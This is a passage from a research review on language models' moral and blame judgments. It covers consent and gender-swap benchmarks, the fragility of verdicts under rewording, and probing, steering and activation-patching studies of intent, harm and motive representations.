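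Arbel asked the models how much consent there was in the bicycle story, but not how much blame the clerk deserved, so none of this tests whether consent removes blame.

Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, gave five models two versions of a story in which Alicia meets Michael at a party and he assaults her. In one version, she first agrees to intimacy, then wants to stop, and he continues by force. The models rated Alicia's trustworthiness and moral character on nine-point scales. People in Liu's benchmark rated the victim about 0.9 points lower if she had agreed to something first, but no model rated her lower for it.

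This is weak evidence that models handle consent well. Of the five models, only the two ChatGPT models gave usable scores for both versions, and both gave Alicia the maximum of 9.0 each time. One of them also gave her 9.0 in a version where nothing bad happened to her, so its ratings could hardly have revealed any effect.

Liu reports that models refused to answer more often when Alicia had not agreed to anything, and suggests that they may regard that version as more harmful. If so, her earlier consent did affect how they responded, and averaging only the valid scores hid this effect.

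In the blame formula, C is 0 in both versions, because Alicia did not consent to what Michael did. A model's answer should therefore stay the same, but it would also stay the same if the model ignored consent. The ratings are also of the victim's character, so they may be a poor measure of how much the models blame Michael.

### The same conflict in other words

For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Tom van Nuenen and Pratik Sachdeva took 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They had one model rewrite each post in 11 ways. Four other models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B) then decided whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites and agreed that all of them preserved the core conflict.

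| What changed | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| A sentence meant to persuade | 10.8% |
| The way the story is told | 24.3% |
| The model explains before giving its verdict | 22.8% |
| The instructions move to the system message | 22.5% |
| The prompt no longer asks for a verdict | 55.0% |

The last three rows come from a smaller sample of unaltered posts.

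Given the same prompt three times, models varied in their verdicts on an average of 8.3% of posts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that trivial edits have little effect beyond this noise, but their comparison probably overstates the noise. The 8.3% figure includes every post on which any of the three runs disagreed, whereas they tested edits by comparing a single verdict on each edited post with the majority verdict on the original. Chance alone would produce fewer changes in the second comparison, so trivial edits may have some effect of their own, though a much smaller one than retelling the story.

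The retellings were supposed to preserve the moral conflict, so models that change about a quarter of their verdicts seem to be relying on a shortcut. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva reply that even these rewrites can subtly change who seems to be in control, how prominent someone's intent is and how close the reader feels to the people involved. They emphasize the narrator's perspective. However, one retelling kept the first person and removed the forum's language, ending with "Am I at fault?", and it still changed 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person version. Perspective therefore can't be the whole explanation, and much of the effect may come from losing the style of a Reddit post.

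Sentences meant to persuade are harder to classify. In one post, a man questions his girlfriend's request for caffeinated tea because caffeine makes her anxious, then asks whether he was wrong. Three of the four models said no one was at fault. When his closing question was changed to "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models switched to blaming him.

His conduct is the same in both versions, but the new sentence shows a different attitude toward it. Other added sentences gave evidence from other people, for example that most of the narrator's friends thought he had overreacted. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that these edits mix new moral evidence with the way the narrator presents it, so a changed verdict could be reasonable.

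That excuse doesn't apply when the story stays the same and only the instructions change. Reordering the verdict and explanation, or putting the instructions in the system message (a separate part of the prompt), adds no evidence about anyone's conduct, yet each changed more than a fifth of verdicts. The 55% figure for prompts with no request for a verdict is less reliable because another model classified the free-form replies, and human annotators agreed with each other on only 66% of such classifications. Reasoning models were not much steadier, changing 19.4% of their verdicts across the different prompts and rewrites.

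Most of the instability came from borderline cases. After edits to the story, 54% of the verdicts that blamed no one changed, compared with 8.9% of those that blamed the other party. Whether a verdict changes category therefore depends on how close the case was to the border as well as how strong the edit was. This is another reason to use graded ratings in a swap test.

### Adding a reason

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) varied details of moral dilemmas that psychologists know to influence people. They started with 302 dilemmas in which an agent can keep or break a moral rule, such as by killing a gang leader to save hostages. One kind of edit spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, another described the victims' suffering more vividly, and a third replaced strangers with people close to the agent, so that the hostages became "your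 family". The researchers gave each version to each of 22 models 60 times, varying the form of the question and the order of the answers.

Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. Most had favored keeping it in the original dilemmas, but Sauter and Schirmer found no sign that the edits merely made them less certain and pushed their answers toward the middle. If that had happened, the models most committed to the rules should have moved furthest, but the size of the shift did not depend on a model's starting point.

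A survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas found shifts in the same direction as the models'. People's answers shifted by 12.2 points when the victims were close to the agent, 10.5 when the suffering was vivid, and 8.3 when the benefits were explicit. But for the average model, explicit benefits had the largest effect and closeness the smallest.

Models that agreed with people more often on the original dilemmas did not necessarily respond to the edits more as people did. GPT-4o Mini agreed with people on 65% of the original dilemmas, and the much smaller OpenHermes 2.5 on only 35%. But for two of the three kinds of edit, OpenHermes's answers shifted more like people's answers than GPT-4o Mini's did. A benchmark that scored only the original verdicts would therefore rank these two models in the wrong order for anyone interested in what changes their answers.

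Some of these shifts may not be shortcuts. Many people think we owe more to our families than to strangers, so changing who the hostages are can reasonably change the verdict. Spelling out a benefit that was already implied gives less reason to change it, and "terrified screams" may only make the existing harm more vivid. Sauter and Schirmer leave open how sensitive models ought to be. They also acknowledge that they had no control with morally irrelevant edits, so part of each shift could be a response to the extra words regardless of their meaning.

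### The same conduct, different people

Gender is a cleaner test, because none of the theories of blame include it and it usually shouldn't change a verdict. For *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) collected 11,270 posts from the same forum, each about a conflict between two people. They kept only posts on which at least 70% of the forum's users agreed. GPT-4o rewrote each post in four versions, one for each combination of the narrator's gender and the other party's. Four language models then judged whether the narrator was at fault.

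Changing one person's gender altered 5.2% to 19.1% of verdicts, depending on the model. Some of these changes must be noise, since the models also varied a little when asked the same thing twice. But noise should favor men and women equally often, and in every model 64% to 73% of the changes favored women.

The narrator's gender mattered less than the other party's. Making the narrator a woman reduced the narrator's odds of being blamed by 9% to 52%, while making the other party a woman multiplied those odds by between 2.7 and 9.2. Only a modest share of verdicts changed, because most posts are far from the point where the verdict would flip. If a narrator has a 5% chance of being blamed, multiplying the odds by 9.2 raises it to about 33%, but a 0.1% chance rises only to about 0.9%.

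In one post, the narrator refuses to move near a partner's university because of rent and debt. All four models cleared a male narrator when the partner was his boyfriend. When the partner was his girlfriend, three of them blamed him, and Llama's explanation was that he had put money ahead of her educational goals.

The edit in this example also turns a same-sex couple into a different-sex one, so Sharma and colleagues repeated the analysis on 6,855 posts that weren't about romance. Making the other party a woman still increased the odds of blame in all four models, though only by a factor of roughly two to four. The narrator's gender had a statistically significant effect in three of the models.

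They also asked the models to rate the other party. The models rated the harm to women slightly higher than the harm to men in the same situation, by about 0.3 to 0.5 points on a ten-point scale, and gave women higher ratings for sympathy. In most of the models, narrators were more likely to lose their innocent verdict in posts where these ratings rose more. A model might therefore weigh harm much as people do and still be biased because gender affects its estimate of the harm. Sharma and colleagues add that the ratings don't establish what caused the verdicts.

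The way a prompt conveys someone's identity can also affect a model's answer. In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) adapted 100 everyday dilemmas in which one of two options is better for a particular person. They either stated that person's gender and race or gave a logic puzzle from which the model could work them out. Compared with stating the identity, the puzzle made models 4.4 percentage points more likely to abandon the option that was better for the person, but only 0.9 points more likely to switch to it.

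Misunderstanding the puzzles doesn't explain the shift. On the hardest puzzles, all but one of the 13 models in the main analysis identified both gender and race correctly more than 93% of the time, and the shift remained when Shafiei and colleagues counted only correct solutions. They conclude that an explicit label prompts better behavior because models associate it with fairness tests. They argue that a mere distraction should have increased switches in both directions. Their explanation is plausible but not conclusive, since solving a puzzle could also make a model less attentive to anyone's interests. An equally hard puzzle about something irrelevant would be a useful control. Three of the models, including GPT-4o, shifted in the person's favor instead.

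A model's verdict could also change depending on whether Nina's intent is stated or only implied, even if the model reaches the same conclusion about what she meant to do.

### The route inside the model

Changing the boyfriend to a girlfriend could affect the verdict in three ways. The model might infer that the refusal to move does her more harm, and blame the narrator for that harm. The word "girlfriend" might instead raise the score for a guilty verdict directly, without the model assessing the harm at all. Or the word might first produce something like sympathy, which then increases both the blame and the harm rating. All three routes lead to the same verdict, and even to the same pattern of ratings.

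Asking the model for its reasons doesn't help much. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that the tone of models' explanations changed with the form of the story, and concluded that the explanations are better seen as rationalizations of the verdict. Llama's remark about educational goals may likewise be a rationalization for blaming the narrator.

An internal test could separate some of these routes. Suppose an experimenter has found the part of the hidden state that represents harm, runs the girlfriend version, and replaces that part with its value from the boyfriend version. If the model now judges the narrator innocent again, gender affected the verdict through the harm the model inferred. If the model still finds him at fault, gender affected the verdict some other way. The same method applies to edits that change a real factor, such as replacing "past" with "through" in the piercing story.

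## Are the factors represented, and do verdicts move when the representations are shifted?

Two studies from late 2026 use probes to read factors of this kind inside models and steering to shift them, rather than copying a factor from one story into another. Yu and colleagues study verdicts of responsibility and blame. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, study the motives a model attributes to a whistleblower.

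### Five factors behind blame

Yu and colleagues' benchmark contains 7,639 questions, each asking how responsible or how blameworthy someone is for a bad outcome, with "no", "low", "medium" and "high" as the possible answers. About five-eighths of the questions come from the 11 templates, which cover eight types of scenario, such as a drowning, an allergic reaction and a military strike. The rest come from Reddit posts that a language model rewrote as short third-person stories. Two experts in social psychology independently answered 8,800 questions, and the researchers kept those on which the experts agreed.

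Each story also has labels for five factors.

| Factor | Present if the person |
|---|---|
| Intention | acted deliberately |
| Voluntariness | acted free of coercion, orders or pressure |
| Foreknowledge | knew what could happen, or should have foreseen it |
| Controllability | had the practical ability to prevent the outcome |
| Obligation | had a duty to prevent the outcome |

None of the 32 models agreed closely with the experts. The best overall, Grok-4.3, gave the same answer on 58% of questions. A hand-written rule based on attribution theory matched only 47% of the experts' answers about blame, even though it was given the correct values of all five factors. Either the rule combines the factors badly or the experts also weighed other things, so a causal model can fail to predict human blame even when its inputs are correct.

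The researchers trained probes on five small models (1 to 8 billion parameters). Each model wrote out its reasoning first, and the probes read the hidden state from which it then predicted its answer. For the template stories, the researchers trained each probe on seven types of scenario and tested it on the eighth. A probe's score is the average of its accuracy on stories with the factor and its accuracy on stories without it, so guessing would score 50%. Intention and obligation were the easiest to read, with scores approaching 90% in Llama-3.1-8B and the two Qwen models. Foreknowledge was harder, especially in the two smallest models.

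A probe could score well just because the model had already written that someone acted on purpose, so Yu and colleagues also trained probes at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. These averaged 73.8%, slightly better than the 71.1% for the other probes. Surface wording is harder to rule out as an explanation for the scores. At most layers of the three larger models, the probes beat classifiers given only short sequences of letters from the story, but the comparison was less favorable in the two smallest models.

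In the templates, obligation depends on a person's role. A parent, for example, has a duty to supervise a child. This creates another possible shortcut, because a probe could do well on these stories by detecting that the question concerns a parent or a boss, even if the model doesn't represent duty.

### Acting deliberately and meaning harm

In this benchmark, "intention" means acting deliberately, not intending the harm, so it would be present in all four versions of the coffee story, including the accident.

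Foreknowledge is the factor that would change in the coffee story, since Grace expects to poison her co-worker only if she thinks the powder is poison. But foreknowledge doesn't match intent exactly. People can foresee a harm without aiming at it, and foreknowledge also counts as present when someone should have foreseen the outcome, as Grace should have if she carelessly used the open jar from the solvent shelf. Still, the results for foreknowledge are more relevant to Grace's intent than the stronger results for intention.

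### Pushing a verdict along one factor

People who act deliberately often know what will happen, so a probe for intention may partly pick up foreknowledge. Before steering, Yu and colleagues remove this overlap from each probe's weights:

r = w − W(WᵀW + γI)⁻¹Wᵀw

v = r / ‖r‖

Here w holds the weights of the probe for one factor, the columns of W hold the weights of the other probes, and γ is a positive number that keeps the calculation stable. The formula subtracts the part of w that the other probes' weights can reproduce. Suppose hidden states had just two numbers and there were only two factors, intention with weights (0.8, 0.6) and foreknowledge with weights (1, 0). With γ close to zero, the formula for intention would subtract (0.8, 0) and leave (0, 0.6), which becomes (0, 1) when scaled to length 1. Moving a hidden state along (0, 1) changes its reading for intention but not for foreknowledge.

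This removes overlap only with the other four factors. Yu and colleagues had no probe for how bad a story sounds or how harsh the verdict will be, so the direction for intention could still encode either.

They then add the direction to the hidden state just before the model answers,

h → h + ηαv,

where η is +1 to strengthen the factor and −1 to weaken it, and α, the strength, is 8 in the main tests. If the original answer was "no", they only strengthen the factor, because the answer can't go any lower. If it was "high", they only weaken it. For "low" and "medium" they try both.

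The edited answer has to beat three others: the model's original answer, its answer after an equally large push in a random direction, and its answer after a push along a direction from a probe trained on shuffled labels. With the answers scored from 0 for "no" to 3 for "high", the difference is

Δ = η × (score after the edit − score of the comparison answer).

A question counts as a success only if Δ is positive for every push tried. For instance, to beat the original answer, a "medium" has to rise to "high" when the factor is strengthened *and* fall to "low" or "no" when it is weakened. A factor passes at a given layer if significantly more than half of the questions succeed against each of the three comparisons (p < 0.01 for each). With 100 questions, this would take at least 63 successes per comparison.

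Five models, five factors and two kinds of verdict make 50 settings per layer tested. At 60% of the way through the network, 33 settings passed, compared with six at 20% and nine at the final layer. Intention and obligation passed for both kinds of verdict in all five models at 60% and 80% depth, so they account for 20 of the 33 passes at 60%. The other three factors passed in 13 of their 30 settings at that depth. Controllability did worst, passing only at isolated layers. Foreknowledge affected both kinds of verdict in the two Llama models but only responsibility in the two Qwen models. For blame, the evidence is therefore weakest for foreknowledge, the factor that best matches what Grace believes.

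The success rule is strict, and the controls make it unlikely that an arbitrary push of the same size would meet it. But passing doesn't show that a model normally weighs the factor. Intention and obligation passed in both DeepSeek-R1-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, even though each model's ranking of people by blame had a correlation of only about 0.01 with the experts' ranking when the model reasoned step by step. Averaged over four kinds of prompt, Llama-3.2-1B matched the experts' answers on blame about 16% of the time, which is worse than choosing among the four answers at random. Pushing along these directions can evidently raise and lower verdicts that are otherwise almost unrelated to how people assign blame.

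The position of the edit may help explain this. A push just before the answer could make the word "high" more likely without affecting any assessment of the person. Yu and colleagues also edited the end of the prompt, before the model wrote its reasoning and answer. Some effects remained, mostly in the Llama models, but they were scattered across factors and layers. The significance tests also treat questions about the same scenario as independent, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

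### A whistleblower's motives

Wu and Shi's study comes closer to testing intent in the sense of wanting someone to get hurt. In their scenario, a physician, Dr Schmitt, bills an insurer for treatments that never took place. A colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out and either tells nobody or reports it to the hospital's compliance office, the authorities or a national newspaper. Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google, used a six-point scale to rate statements about why Dr Bauer acted this way. There were three statements for each of four motives: duty, concern for others, self-interest and intent to harm. Human ratings came from earlier studies by Brotzeller and colleagues.

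The model rated Dr Bauer more charitably than people did. When he reported the fraud, it rated his concern for others about a point higher than people did and his self-interest about a point lower. It also rated his intent to harm 0.5 to 1 point lower, whether or not he reported anything. Four Claude models gave broadly similar ratings.

The low ratings of malice could mean that the model represents little malice in Dr Bauer, or that it represents more than it reports, for example because training discouraged it from accusing people who expose fraud. To find out which, Wu and Shi took two measurements from each run, just before the model answered. They calculated the expected rating, which is the average of the digits 1 to 6 weighted by the model's probability for each, and used a probe to read the motive from the hidden state.

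A probability-weighted rating and a probe's score have different units. Wu and Shi put them on one scale using 70 everyday events, each written in four versions that differ only in the stated motive. For example, Tom tells his landlord that the tenant upstairs keeps a dog. He does so because the lease forbids pets, because the dog is alone all day, because he hopes to get the tenant's larger flat, or because he wants to get the tenant into trouble after an argument. For either measurement,

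index = (reading − average for the opposite motive) / (average for the stated motive − average for the opposite motive).

The opposite of duty is intent to harm, and the opposite of concern for others is self-interest. An index of 1 means the reading for Dr Bauer equals the average for texts that state the motive, and 0 means it equals the average for texts that state the opposite. Suppose the model rated intent to harm at 4 on average in the texts about spite and 1.5 in the texts about duty. A rating of 2 for Dr Bauer would then give an index of 0.2.

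| Motive | Office: probe | Office: rating | Authorities: probe | Authorities: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.75 |

The ratings and probe readings are both close to zero for intent to harm and self-interest, so the low ratings seem to reflect weak representation. For duty and concern for others, the ratings are far above the probe readings. The index above 1 for duty means the model rated Dr Bauer as more dutiful than people whose sense of duty the text states outright.

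The result for intent to harm is less certain than the table suggests. The probe readings exceed the ratings by 0.12 and 0.15, as they would if the ratings slightly understated the malice the model represents. Both 95% intervals include zero, but each estimate is at the edge of its interval, so the ratings may still understate it. When Dr Bauer went to the newspaper, both measurements of intent to harm rose to about 0.5, so the model doesn't treat all whistleblowers as equally innocent.

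### Would the probes have detected malice?

A low reading means little unless the probe can detect the motive when it is present. Wu and Shi checked this by adding a sentence that stated the motive. Stating that Dr Bauer "wanted to harm Dr Schmitt" raised the probe reading for intent to harm to between 0.90 and 1.01, and the rating to between 0.52 and 1.02. Stating a hope for career advancement raised the probe reading for self-interest to between 0.57 and 0.68.

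Stating a sense of duty raised the probe reading for duty from 0.42–0.69 to 0.84–0.92. The ratings for duty were already above 1 and rose less. This supports the view that the model overstates duty when it answers, since the probe readings differ more clearly between stated and merely plausible duty than the ratings do.

They also checked that the probes weren't reacting to single words or to any added sentence. They used only layers where the probe for intent to harm gave a low reading when the text denied that intent, and where adding "Dr Bauer did this on a Tuesday afternoon" hardly changed the readings.

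Implied motives are a harder test for the probes. A sentence giving Dr Bauer a grudge against Dr Schmitt raised the probe reading for intent to harm by 0.24 and the rating by 0.20. But a sentence saying that the two were rivals for a job raised the probe reading for self-interest by only 0.03, while the rating rose by 0.50. The self-interest probe may therefore miss motives that the text only implies, so its low readings in the original story are weaker evidence than the low readings for intent to harm.

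The model's sentence completions also support this. Wu and Shi had it complete a sentence about why an employee in a similar insurance scenario acted as he did. A wish to harm or embarrass colleagues appeared in 0% to 1% of its completions, compared with 8.5% to 16.3% of people's answers. Adding a sentence that gave the employee a grudge raised the model's figure to between 55% and 93%. With an equally long sentence about moving an armchair instead, the figure was between 0% and 7%.

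### Steering the motives

Wu and Shi then tried to bring the ratings to the human level by steering. After layer 33 of 48, they changed the hidden state at the answer position:

h → h + α(μ₁ − μ₀).

For each motive, μ₁ is the average hidden state for texts that state it, and μ₀ is the average for texts that state its opposite. The researchers added the difference, μ₁ − μ₀, to strengthen intent to harm and self-interest, and subtracted it to weaken duty and concern for others. At α = 1, they added or subtracted the whole difference.

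| Motive pushed | Gap from human rating before | Strength that closed it | Effect on another rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent to harm, up | −0.70 | 0.88 | Concern for others rose from 0.53 to 0.78 above the human level |
| Self-interest, up | −0.89 | 0.92 | Concern for others rose from 0.53 to 1.15 above it |
| Duty, down | +0.37 | 0.90 | Concern for others fell to 0.81 below it |
| Concern for others, down | +0.53 | 0.27 | Duty fell only from 0.37 to 0.33 above it |

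Increasing α from 0 to 0.8 reduced the gap for duty only from 0.37 to 0.26, but at α = 1 the rating was 0.80 *below* the human level. Wu and Shi connect this threshold with their finding that the model adds duty when it reports. The threshold could also come from the rating scale. If the model gives nearly all its probability to the highest digits, the shift has to overcome a wide margin before the expected rating changes much.

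They conclude that the pushes acted "by valence rather than by motive", because pushing up either of the two malevolent motives raised the ratings of both. But valence alone can't explain the last column of the table. Pushing up self-interest moves the hidden state away from texts about people who care for others and toward texts about selfish people, yet the model rated Dr Bauer's concern for others much higher.

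A simpler explanation is that the directions partly encode the answer. Wu and Shi computed each direction from texts followed by statements about the motive they were steering. When the statement is about self-interest, the correct rating is high for selfish texts and low for caring ones, so the difference between the two groups also includes the difference between a high answer and a low one. Adding that direction could raise the rating of any statement. When the statement is about concern for others, the correct ratings are reversed, so pushing concern down should lower every rating. The results fit this explanation, since pushing either malevolent motive up also raised concern for others, and pushing either benevolent motive down lowered the ratings of all the other motives.

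This explanation can't be complete. In an earlier experiment at layer 30, Wu and Shi used the difference between texts about spite and texts about concern for others. Pushes up to α = 1 in either direction changed the rating of intent to harm but left the rating of concern nearly unchanged. Doubling the push removed this selectivity.

Detecting a motive with a probe also doesn't guarantee that steering along the probe's direction will change the verdict. Wu and Shi tried steering along the weights of the probe for intent to harm, but even shifts of five times the distance between the two groups of texts barely moved the rating. At ten to twenty times that distance, the model stopped answering with a digit. The successful steering in the table used differences between averages instead, so it doesn't confirm that the model uses the direction the probe reads.

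### Why a swap would be stronger evidence

A steering direction may carry general badness, or the answer itself, along with the intended factor. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) steered 14 models toward broad moral concerns such as care and loyalty. This changed the models' answers about those concerns, but also their answers about personal values and political ideology. In the case of Nina's accidental piercing, steering toward intent should make the verdict harsher, but so should steering toward malice, unpleasantness or the word "high". Swapping in Nina's intent from the piercing that Omar accepted rules out unpleasantness and the word "high" as explanations for a harsher verdict.

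The experimenter also chooses the size of a steering push. Suppose stories in which Grace means no harm have a value of 1 along some direction, and stories in which she means to kill have a value of 3. A swap from the attempt into the accident adds 2. A push of 8 would give the accident a value of 9, which no real story produces, so we might learn little from the model's response about how it handles real stories. Yu and colleagues use the same α for every story, and note that the same number may be a larger relative change in one model than in another. Wu and Shi's α is easier to interpret, because an α of 1 is the gap between two groups of real texts. But they picked the value of α at which each average rating matched the human one, so the match isn't evidence that the model judges as people do. Even at those values, steering reproduced the human pattern across the four versions well only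 for intent to harm.

A swap also yields a specific predicted verdict, such as 0.9 when intent is moved into the accidental piercing. Yu and colleagues predict only that strengthening a factor will make a verdict harsher and weakening it will make it milder. Under their rule, a model also fails when it correctly ignores a factor. In Malle and colleagues' path model, for instance, obligation matters only when the harm was unintentional, so a language model that followed it would rightly leave many verdicts unchanged when obligation was strengthened or weakened.

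Yu and colleagues' benchmark could support a stronger test. Five of its templates have three people and 64 versions each, enough for every combination of intention and foreknowledge across the three. An experimenter could take a story in which someone lacked foreknowledge and copy in the foreknowledge component from the version in which that person had it. The predicted verdict would be the experts' answer to the second version. Using the hidden state just before the answer would avoid matching differently worded stories token by token, but that position may already contain the verdict, so the end of the prompt would be a better place to try.

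### What is missing

No published study seems to have probed consent as a separate factor in moral verdicts. Voluntariness in Yu and colleagues' benchmark differs from consent because it records whether the person who acted was free to choose, not whether the person affected agreed.

The closest work is about privacy. In *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, Wang, Xiong and Shu (2026) study whether models recognize when it is appropriate to share someone's information. They vary the type of information, who receives it, and the terms for sharing it, which can include permission, as when Jordan has explicitly agreed that a coworker may discuss a health condition. In four models, the hidden states contained a separate subspace for each of the three factors. A classifier could identify a factor's value almost perfectly from that factor's subspace, but only at chance from the other two.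 The researchers generated the stories from templates, so the classifiers may have learned to recognize particular phrases about permission instead of permission itself.

Their steering results suggest caution about testing consent in the same way. On a set of confidentiality scenarios, Llama-3.1-8B revealed private information 24.1% of the time. Steering along the direction for the terms of sharing, which was meant to protect privacy, raised that rate to 53.3%. Steering along either of the other two directions alone also increased it, while steering along all three together reduced it to 2.6%. Even when a factor is easy to read from the model, shifting it alone can move behavior the wrong way. These tests measured what the model revealed rather than how it judged blame, so they don't show whether consent removes blame.

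Every story in Yu and colleagues' benchmark has a bad outcome, so a probe trained on it could not learn to tell harm from its absence. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) describes "care/harm" probes that separate sentences on that moral theme from neutral ones. Such a probe might respond equally to a stabbing and to a knife that just misses, which a test of blame needs to distinguish.

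Intent has better coverage, but no study connects all the steps. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) describes probes for the intent of the user writing the prompt, not a character's. Its design is still useful because the probe reads a token in a closing passage that is identical in both versions, so it can't succeed just by recognizing the word at that position. Wu and Shi read a character's intent to harm, but while the model is answering a statement that names the motive, such as "Dr Bauer wanted to harm others". The question's wording can strongly affect what researchers find in a hidden state. When Liga and colleagues included the word "morally", for example, moral words dominated their reading of which standard the model was applying. Wu and Shi's results don't show whether the model would represent Dr Bauer's intent if asked only how much he was to blame, or whether shifting that representation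 would change the answer.

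## What have swaps of internal states in moral prompts shown so far?

In at least three studies, researchers copied internal states from one run into another while a model was answering a moral prompt. Liga and colleagues used short phrases about good and bad conduct. *Decoded but Unused* (2026), an anonymous workshop submission, describes swaps between sympathetic and condemning accounts of the same event. In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bianca Raimondi, Daniela Dalbagno and Maurizio Gabbrielli copied states between two versions of a model as they judged whether someone had intentionally caused a side effect.

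| Study | What the researchers copied | From | Into |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liga and colleagues | The output of one attention head | The run on the better version of a phrase | The run on the worse version |
| *Decoded but Unused* | The hidden state at the last token after a chosen layer | A sympathetic or condemning account | The opposite account of the same event |
| Raimondi and colleagues | The hidden states after one layer | The model before fine-tuning | The same model after fine-tuning, on the same prompt |

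None of the three experiments copied intent, harm or consent on its own. They also used no causal model to predict an answer that neither original run had given, so they are activation patching, not interchange interventions.

### The same heads for cruelty and bad manners

Liga and colleagues asked whether the parts of a model that produce moral verdicts are specific to morality. Of the 227 pairs that passed the check by human raters, 80 differ morally, as "comforting a crying child" and "mocking a crying child" do. Another 107 differ by some other norm, such as etiquette (greeting or avoiding the host of a party), prudence, taste or the quality of someone's evidence. The other 40 compare better and worse things, such as two harvests, and don't involve anyone's conduct.

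The score S for a phrase is the total probability the model gives to 14 approving words, such as "justified", minus the total for 14 disapproving ones, such as "wrong". For each pair, the researchers ran the worse version but replaced the output of one attention head, at every token, with its output on the better version. They then did the same for every other head. For pair i and head h,

effect(i, h) = S(worse version, with h copied from the better one) − S(worse version)

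share(i, h) = |effect(i, h)| / sum of |effect(i, k)| over all heads k.

Shares let us compare pairs where all the effects are large with pairs where they are all small, but they aren't fractions of the verdict. On an earlier set of moral pairs, the absolute effects of all the heads in Llama-3.2-1B added up to about 3.5 on average, while the better and worse versions differed in score by 0.39, so many of the effects must overlap or cancel out.

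The researchers had already used 73 other moral pairs to pick, in each of 14 models, the ten attention heads whose effects most favored moral pairs over descriptive ones. If those heads respond to moral content, their share of the effect should be larger on moral pairs than on pairs about other norms. If they respond to the word "morally", they should matter much less when the prompt ends in just "is".

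The results matched neither prediction. With the word "morally" included, the ten heads' share on moral pairs was 1.00 times their share on other norms (97.5% interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word, it was 0.90 times (0.84 to 0.96), and the ten heads still carried four to five times the share of ten random heads. In a model with 512 heads, that would be roughly 8% to 10% of the total.

The heads' role doesn't seem to depend on a norm. The researchers added 58 pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle. When the prompt lacked the word "morally", the ten heads carried the same share on these pairs as on pairs about norms.

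This doesn't show that the models use a shortcut. Malle and colleagues apply their path model of blame to any norm violation, so a language model that followed it could well use the same heads for cruelty and rudeness. The raffle result is harder to explain this way, since nobody is to blame for losing a raffle. The two results could both be explained if these heads help turn the model's assessment into approval or disapproval, and any weighing of intent or consent happens elsewhere. If so, these heads would be a poor place to look for Nina's intent. Copying their outputs from the piercing that Omar accepted should make the verdict on the accident milder, whereas a swap of intent should make it harsher.

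### How much the verdict depends on those heads

Liga and colleagues tested whether the models depend on these ten heads by replacing each head's output with its average over all prompts. With "morally" in the prompt, this removed a median of 23% of the gap between the better and worse versions of moral pairs, and 28% for pairs about other norms. Without the word, the medians were 18% and 21%.

They repeated the test on 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, an existing benchmark of everyday moral judgments. Half describe acceptable conduct, such as training a dog to shake hands, and half unacceptable conduct, such as smothering a baby. Removing the ten heads reduced the gap between the two groups' average scores by 37% to 39%, depending on the prompt, compared with 1% to 3% for ten random heads.

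The models could still mostly tell acceptable scenarios from unacceptable ones. With "morally" in the prompt, the chance that a random acceptable scenario scored higher than a random unacceptable one fell only from 90% to 86%. Every ETHICS scenario is about morality, so this test can't show whether the heads have an effect specific to moral questions.

The heads were less clearly necessary when the answer contained no evaluative word. In this test, the model chose between the two versions of a pair, labelled A and B. Removing the ten heads eliminated a median of 24% of the gap on moral pairs, but it had a larger effect than removing any of 20 random sets of heads in only six of the 14 models. The heads may therefore work partly by producing words like "good" and "wrong", which matters for anyone who uses such words to measure blame.

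### When the difference reaches the last token

Liga and colleagues also copied whole hidden states, one layer at a time. Copying the state at the words that differ, such as "comforting" and "mocking", closed half the gap only in about the first quarter of the network. Copying the state at the last token closed half the gap from 53% of the way through the network onward, or from 67% onward if the prompt contained "morally".

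In a model with 32 layers, this suggests swapping intent roughly between layers 8 and 17, or between 8 and 21 with "morally". Earlier than that, a swap at the differing words would be close to editing the text, and later, a swap at the last token could copy much of the finished verdict. These figures come from short phrases, though, and may not hold for a story that spreads intent, harm and consent over several sentences.

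The difference arrived at about the same time for moral pairs and pairs about other norms. Adding "morally" delayed it more than changing the subject did.

### Features that follow a word

The researchers also looked for moral features with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to approximate each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large set. Each direction is a feature, and its weight measures how active it is on a given prompt. They had 14 sets of features, covering seven of their models, and selected the features that separated moral prompts from neutral ones.

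Most of these features responded to the word "morally". Adding it to phrases about things, such as a harvest after steady rain, made the features 70% to 99% as active as on moral phrases. Without the word, moral phrases activated them at 1% to 33% of the usual level. Starting the sentence with "Morally speaking" barely activated them, so they seem to track the word at the end of the prompt rather than the topic.

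An experimenter who labeled these features "moral" and copied them between prompts would mostly be copying information about the question. Keeping the question the same in both prompts avoids this mistake, but it wouldn't make the features informative about intent, because the autoencoders captured little of the difference between the two versions of a pair.

### What the models know about the standard

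The models can distinguish morality from etiquette even though they use some of the same heads for both. Liga and colleagues gave them five examples, then had them complete phrases ending in "is a matter of". For 81% to 92% of the prompts, the models gave the highest probability to the standard the human raters had chosen, while guessing would match the raters 20% of the time.

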